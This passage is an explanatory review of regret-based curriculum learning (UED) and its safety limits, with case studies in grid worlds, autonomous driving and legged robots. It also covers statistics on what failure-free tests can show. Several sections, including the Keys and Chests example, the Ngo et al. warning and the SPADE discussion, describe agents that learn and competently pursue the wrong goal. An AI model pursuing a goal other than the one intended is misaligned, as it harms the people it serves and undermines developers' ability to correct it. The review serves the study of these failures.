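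In Keys and Chests, a poor regret estimate made ACCEL do worse than domain randomisation, although ACCEL did well with exact regret. A mouse that wanders among ten chests will sometimes open several by luck, so the highest return on record is a reasonable estimate of the best possible return. With only three chests, lucky runs are rare. Suppose the best policy would open all three, but the mouse usually opens one and has never opened more. The estimated regret is then close to zero when the true regret is about two, so the teacher drops levels that would correct the agent. Editing makes this worse by filling the buffer with variations on the levels that ACCEL wrongly kept.

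### More capable agents and more capable teachers

UED can make an agent more capable without correcting its goal, for example by teaching the mouse to reach the corner in any maze. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that methods which normally improve generalisation can be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong. They describe an agent that plans using a model of the world and a model of the reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model only makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

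Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat this warning, but they argue that regret-based training could become more useful as AI systems improve. A more capable system should make a teacher that is better at finding or building the rare levels where an agent pursues the wrong goal. This depends on developers using the new capabilities in the teacher as well as in the agent, and even an excellent teacher can't correct a mistaken reward.

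A similar teacher already exists for language models. In *SPADE* (2026), a language model designs environments for a reasoning agent and writes a short hint for each one. Regret is high when the agent succeeds with the hint and fails without it, so the agent with the hint plays the role of PAIRED's antagonist. If the agent fails even with the hint, the designer gets little reward, which discourages impossible environments. The method improved results on reasoning and coding benchmarks for every model size tested. However, those benchmarks measure capability rather than whether the agent pursues the intended goal, and a hint can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal only if the hint points towards the intended one.

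### Low regret and actual harm

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) raise a different objection in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, which is that regret doesn't show whether an outcome was disappointing or harmful. An agent with a regret of 5 might have earned 5 where 10 was possible, or −4 where the best possible was 1. They apply this objection to much of the theory on AI alignment, and include Abdel Sadek and colleagues' work as an example.

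One proposal is to compare the agent with a baseline, the value people would get if it were not deployed. Any outcome below the baseline is detrimental. How bad it is depends on how it compares with a second reference point, the value of a world whose state has nothing to do with human preferences. In the main illustration, people have spent a long time building a city in Minecraft. A robot that knocks over a vase lowers the value slightly below the baseline, while an agent that reduces the city to random blocks lowers it to the second reference point.

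By this standard, the mouse that ignores the cheese is useless but harmless, because it earns nothing and the developer would also get nothing without a mouse.

The objection is weaker for a policy whose regret is close to zero. If the agent can choose to do nothing, the best possible return is at least as high as the baseline, so an agent within 0.01 of the best can't be more than 0.01 below the baseline. In the three grid worlds, however, the reward counted only cheese and opened chests, so regret would not reflect any other damage.

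## What does the method offer where failure is costly, as in driving?

Driving is a harder test for UED than mazes, because the levels have to resemble real traffic and a bad policy could injure people. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* presents CL4AD, a method that applies PLR to real traffic recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. The baseline is random sampling, because developers who use very fast driving simulators usually choose such recordings that way.

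### Replaying recorded traffic

Each level in CL4AD is a recorded scene of about nine seconds. The GPUDrive simulator puts the vehicles in their recorded starting positions, and a single policy then drives all of them, up to 64 per scene. Each vehicle observes its surroundings within 50 metres and must come within 2 metres of where its real counterpart ended up. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching that goal and a penalty of 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road, but the scene continues after either mistake.

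The team compared seven scores for choosing which scenes to replay. Four were familiar: PLR's original prediction-error score, positive value loss, MaxMC and learnability. For learnability, p(1−p), the solve rate p is the share of vehicles in a scene that reach their goals. A fifth score uses the same formula but counts a vehicle as successful only if it arrives without hitting anything or leaving the road. Suppose all ten vehicles in a scene reach their goals, but five hit something on the way. The scene's ordinary learnability is 1 × 0 = 0, the lowest possible score, but its score under the stricter version is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest. The last two scores measure how far the vehicles' positions or actions differ from those of the recorded drivers.

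With 1,000 training scenes, PLR reached 99% success on unseen scenes a billion steps earlier than random sampling, saving 77% of the training time. With 10,000 scenes, the best versions needed over 55% fewer steps to reach 99%. With 80,000 scenes, the largest set, the best version needed 72% fewer, but a simple rule that favoured scenes with many vehicles did just as well. That rule gave no advantage with fewer scenes, so a developer could not have relied on it, but its success with the largest set shows that a teacher can sometimes work without estimating regret or learnability.

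Crowded scenes may stay useful for longer because the same policy drives every vehicle. When an update makes some vehicles better at merging, they take new paths and create new conflicts for the others. Scores therefore go out of date quickly, and the team found it helped to spread replay over more scenes than earlier UED work did. Updating the scores took only about 1% of training time.

### Does faster learning make the car safer?

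Random sampling also reached 99% success, but later in training. The main benefit of CL4AD is therefore faster training, and a developer with enough computing time might reach a similar success rate with either method.

The 99% figure also comes from very easy drives. Waymo's public test recordings contain only about one second of movement, so each vehicle's goal is about one second away. The paper notes that such a short test gives vehicles less time to crash or leave the road. Vehicles that collide but still reach their goals also count as successes.

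With MaxMC as the score, the team compared a buffer of 100 scenes with one of 1,000. The smaller buffer helped the policy reach a high success rate early, but it also led to more collisions and more driving off the road over the first 600 policy updates. The team attributes this to the teacher spending less time on the wider set of scenes where the remaining safety failures occurred. The difference disappeared later in training.

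CL4AD did not make driving more realistic. The team used a set of measures from a Waymo competition, which compare a policy's behaviour with that of the recorded drivers. Higher scores mean closer agreement:

| Driver | Overall, policy drives all vehicles | Overall, policy drives one vehicle | Leaving the road, policy drives one vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.999 |
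| Random sampling | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.804 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.657 | 0.624 | 0.649 |
| PLR, stricter learnability | 0.649 | 0.586 | 0.529 |
| PLR, learnability | 0.628 | 0.556 | 0.424 |

The policy trained on randomly sampled scenes drove more like a human than any trained with PLR, even when PLR chose scenes by how unrealistically the policy drove. Choosing scenes this way can make the policy train on them again, but the reward still depends only on reaching the goal and avoiding collisions and road edges. The last column is the most worrying because, if the recorded drivers rarely left the road, the low scores suggest that the PLR policies left it more often than the randomly trained one did. In the ordinary test, however, PLR with MaxMC had an off-road rate near zero, and the one-second goals may explain the difference.

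### Junctions in a simulated city

Two smaller studies used CARLA, a simulator with realistic streets and camera images. Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2024) describe their study, *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving*, as the first application of UED to driving. Their teacher set the car's route through a junction, the number and speed of other vehicles, and whether those vehicles kept a safe distance and obeyed traffic lights. An optimiser searched for settings with high estimated regret, and a replay buffer stored the results. Early in training, the teacher moved towards easy scenes, in which the car drove straight on and met few other vehicles.

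On 12 held-out scenes, agents trained this way did about as well as randomly trained ones at first. Later in training, the randomly trained agents had larger drops in performance. The result is modest, and it comes from three runs per method of only 150,000 steps each.

Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, found a larger difference with a version of ACCEL. Their car drove from camera images through junctions without traffic lights. The teacher's edits changed the car's destination, altered another road user, or added or removed one. The test used junctions that the car had never seen, at three levels of traffic. Each cell gives the success rate and then the collision rate:

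| Traffic, as a share of the maximum | Fixed training scenes | Random scenes | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% / 53% | 71% / 29% | 80% / 20% |
| 75% | 31% / 67% | 55% / 45% | 68% / 32% |
| 100% | 16% / 83% | 35% / 65% | 56% / 44% |

In driving, ACCEL produced a safer policy than random training did, and trained it faster. In the heaviest traffic, its car had about a third fewer collisions than the randomly trained car, but it still crashed in 44% of attempts, at an average speed of only about 8 km/h. Part of ACCEL's lead may also be temporary, since its success rate in the heaviest traffic was 38 percentage points higher than that of random training after one million updates, but 21 points higher after two million.

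### From the simulator to physical robots

Related methods have produced policies for physical robots. In *Environment as Policy*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained a teacher to move the gates of a drone-racing track. The teacher's reward was highest when the drone's performance on a track ranked in the middle of the current batch, a criterion closer to learnability than to regret. In simulation, the resulting policy completed all six unseen test tracks, while a policy trained on random tracks completed two. The team also flew the policy on a real drone, which completed unseen tracks with competitive lap times. The policy received the relative positions of the next gates as input, so it did not have to find them in camera images.

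In *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Li and Hutter (2026) used learning progress to choose combinations of terrain and speed for training walking robots. A physical ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, then reached 2.5 metres per second on stairs, slopes and gravel. In their simulations, PLR did worse than learning progress, and its results varied a lot between runs.

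A robot can move fast and complete its task while still damaging itself. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) therefore replays training conditions according to their predicted danger. The method, PSC, trains a separate network to predict future danger from excessive tilting, legs folding too close to the body, and knocks to the thighs and shanks. It uses the average of the worst one-sixteenth of the predicted outcomes to choose which terrain and random events, such as changes in friction, to repeat. PSC doesn't change the robot's reward.

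The team, from the robot maker ANYbotics, sent ANYmal-D robots over a 25 cm step, with 300 crossings per method. These are averages per 100 crossings:

| Training method | Crossings with a shank collision | Foot scuffs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terrain curriculum | 25.7 | 31.0 |
| Learning progress | 29.0 | 14.3 |
| PSC | 10.7 | 29.0 |

The learning-progress curriculum beat the standard one in the team's simulated benchmark, but it did not reduce shank collisions on the real step. On a staircase, robots trained with PSC had no shank collisions in 50 trips up and down, while robots trained with the standard curriculum had collisions on 33 trips. Their speeds were almost identical.

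These results are some of the most useful for a cautious operator, because they are counts of a specific kind of harm on real machines. But they support replay by predicted danger rather than by regret, and the team did not test PLR on the physical robots. The results may not hold for other machines, since even in simulation Gilewicz and colleagues found no curriculum that was best on all five of their walking robots.

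### How much does a test without failures prove?

Suppose an operator tests a finished policy on n levels, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any f for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 levels this is about 3 in 10,000. With one failure among the 10,000, the limit would rise to about 4.7 in 10,000.

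Whether 3 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the situation comes up. If each level is one junction and each car crosses 100 junctions a day, a fleet of 1,000 cars could still have up to 30 failures a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the operator would need about three million levels without a failure. A fast simulator could run that many, but physical trials are far more expensive. Fifty collision-free trips on a staircase are consistent with a collision rate of almost 6%, even if the trips are independent, and they provide no evidence about other staircases.

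The limit also applies only to the distribution that supplied the test levels. Suppose a car fails on 20% of icy roads and nowhere else. If one test level in 1,000 is icy, the car's failure rate in the test distribution is 2 in 10,000, and it has about a 14% chance of passing all 10,000 levels. Where 5% of trips are icy, the same car fails on 1% of trips, more than 30 times the limit from the test. Levels chosen by an adaptive teacher can't replace the test levels, because they misrepresent how often conditions occur.

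The operator must also test on fresh levels. If developers adjust the policy after each failed test and retest it on the same levels, a clean result may only show that they have fitted the policy to those levels.

In theory, a minimax regret policy that meets Dennis and colleagues' conditions succeeds on every solvable level, however rare, so it does not require knowing how often each level occurs. But nobody has shown that training produces such a policy for a realistic driving task, and testing a policy on a sample of levels cannot establish that it succeeds on all the solvable ones.

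### Situations outside the level space

A policy that has no failures in testing may still fail in situations that the simulator cannot represent. CL4AD used GPUDrive with only vehicles, so its policies never practised stopping for a pedestrian. Abouelazm and colleagues also leave pedestrians and cyclists for future work.

With recorded traffic, the designer does not have to imagine every scene, and training stays closer to what happens on real roads. *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have worked hard to make simulated physics realistic but have often neglected the realism of the simulated tasks, and that adaptive curricula can widen the gap between simulated and real tasks. The group's later method, GACL, mixes in real tasks for this reason.

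Even a large set of recordings misses rare events, though. CL4AD's 80,000 nine-second scenes contain 200 hours of traffic. If the recordings were a random sample, an event that happens once in 1,000 hours would have about an 82% chance of not appearing in them.

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* proposes two ways to go beyond the recordings. ACCEL could edit real scenes by shifting vehicles, changing their speeds or adding new ones, as long as the scene remains drivable. Generative models could produce new scenes, including dangerous ones that the policy handles badly. Both approaches would widen the range of levels, but the operator would still not know how often the new scenes occur.

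### Errors in the simulator

A simulator can include the right situation and still get its physics wrong. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes errors in what the robot observes, in how objects move and in how it carries out commands. In a driving simulator, headlights might blind the car's cameras less than they would in reality, the tires might grip a wet road too well, or the brakes might respond a fraction of a second too soon.

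Measurements on the real machine can reduce these errors, but some do not show up in the data. A heavy car with strong brakes and a light car with weak brakes can stop in the same distance, so an engineer who sees only those stops cannot tell which simulated car is right. If both cars then carry the same load of passengers, the light car needs a longer distance to stop than the heavy one. As *Physical AI* points out, success under the conditions used for calibration does not guarantee success under others.

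A developer can make uncertain physical properties part of the level, as PSC does with friction and other random conditions, or mix real experience into training. The survey reports an experiment with a robot arm and a humanoid in which a joint training method that included combining real demonstrations with simulated data raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%. It also recommends real-world tests that include conditions nobody calibrated for and report the three kinds of error separately, because an operator who only learns that a car failed won't know whether to fix the cameras, the tyre model or the brakes.

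### Harms that the reward leaves out

Regret measures lost reward, so a teacher that maximises it has no incentive to find harms that don't reduce reward. In Brunnbauer and colleagues' study, the reward covered only progress along the route and driving at the target speed. Collisions had no separate penalty, although a crash could reduce the car's future progress. CL4AD's reward penalises collisions but leaves out speed limits, comfort and smooth lane changes.

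The real-step experiment shows that a harm can increase when the safety cost omits it. PSC's safety cost counted knocks to the thighs and shanks but not to the feet. Compared with the learning-progress curriculum, PSC reduced shank collisions by 63% but doubled foot scuffs. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that PSC had shifted contact from one part of the leg to another. On the staircase, foot scuffs fell from 14 to 7, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. For a robot, a scuffed foot may be acceptable if it prevents damage to the shank, but an operator needs counts of both to judge that.

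In CL4AD's case, choosing different scenes did not make the driving more realistic, so the remedy is to change the reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues propose predicting each kind of failure separately instead of adding them into one number, which would let a developer see when one harm falls while another rises. Someone still has to identify the harms, and a reward that leaves one out can teach the agent to pursue the wrong goal or to pursue the right one carelessly.

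### Danger that no policy can avoid

Regret is zero on a level where every policy crashes with the same loss of reward, so the teacher moves on to other levels. This is sensible for training but dangerous for an operator, who needs to know that the level exists.

Suppose a scene begins with a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a fallen tree, with no room to steer round it. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so it can't avoid hitting the tree. If the scene starts five seconds earlier, the tree is 110 metres away. A policy that slows down in time then gets more reward than one that crashes, so the crashing policy has positive regret. Whether the danger counts as avoidable therefore depends on when the designer starts the scene. This matters particularly for short recordings, which may begin after the decision that caused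 the danger.

Longer scenes would therefore help, and so would a reward that depends on the speed of impact. The car can't avoid the tree in the shorter scene, but full braking would reduce its speed from 20 to about 15.5 metres per second. A policy that doesn't brake has no regret in that scene if every collision carries the same penalty, but it does have regret if the penalty grows with speed.

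A score based on danger can also draw attention to these levels. For example, PSC's predicted cost stays high on terrain that no policy crosses safely. Replaying that terrain repeatedly would waste training time, so PSC mixes in uniform sampling and chooses only from terrain that the ordinary curriculum has already made available. But the score is useful to an operator even when training can't lower it. A delivery company could use it to route vehicles around a junction where no policy is safe.

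### Searching for failures before deployment

The same search methods can test a policy after training, a use Dennis and colleagues had in mind from the start. Ovinnikov and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, who used failure predictors to search for rare catastrophic outcomes during evaluation.

Searching for difficult conditions can reveal in minutes failures that random testing misses. Suppose one trip in 1,000 is icy and a car fails on one icy trip in ten, for an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A random test of 10,000 trips has about a 37% chance of finding no failures. If the tester made half of those trips icy, the car would fail about 500 times.

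That number is not the car's failure rate, but the operator can recover the rate by weighting each failure:

failure rate = average over test levels of [P(θ)/Q(θ)] × F(θ)

P(θ) is the probability of the level in real use, Q(θ) is its probability in the test, and F(θ) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Each icy trip has a weight of P(θ)/Q(θ) = 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, so 500 failures on icy trips in a test of 10,000 trips give the correct failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The calculation requires a good estimate of how common ice is, and the tester must be able to produce every kind of level on which the car might fail. A search that stops at the first crash is useful for finding a fault, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

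UED can also help engineers plan physical tests. *Towards Agent-Based Test Support Systems* (Ogbodo, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used ACCEL to train an agent that decides where to put sensors on a structure for vibration tests, which engineers run on aircraft and spacecraft before they fly. The case study used a steel cantilever, a beam fixed at one end, and the levels differed in the range of vibration frequencies under study. The agent moved one sensor at a time and earned a reward when the new arrangement would give more information about how the beam vibrates. One trained agent could then suggest sensor positions for different frequency ranges without a new optimisation for each. Engineers can check those positions against a conventional calculation before they attach any sensors, a safeguard that is not available when a car enters a junction.
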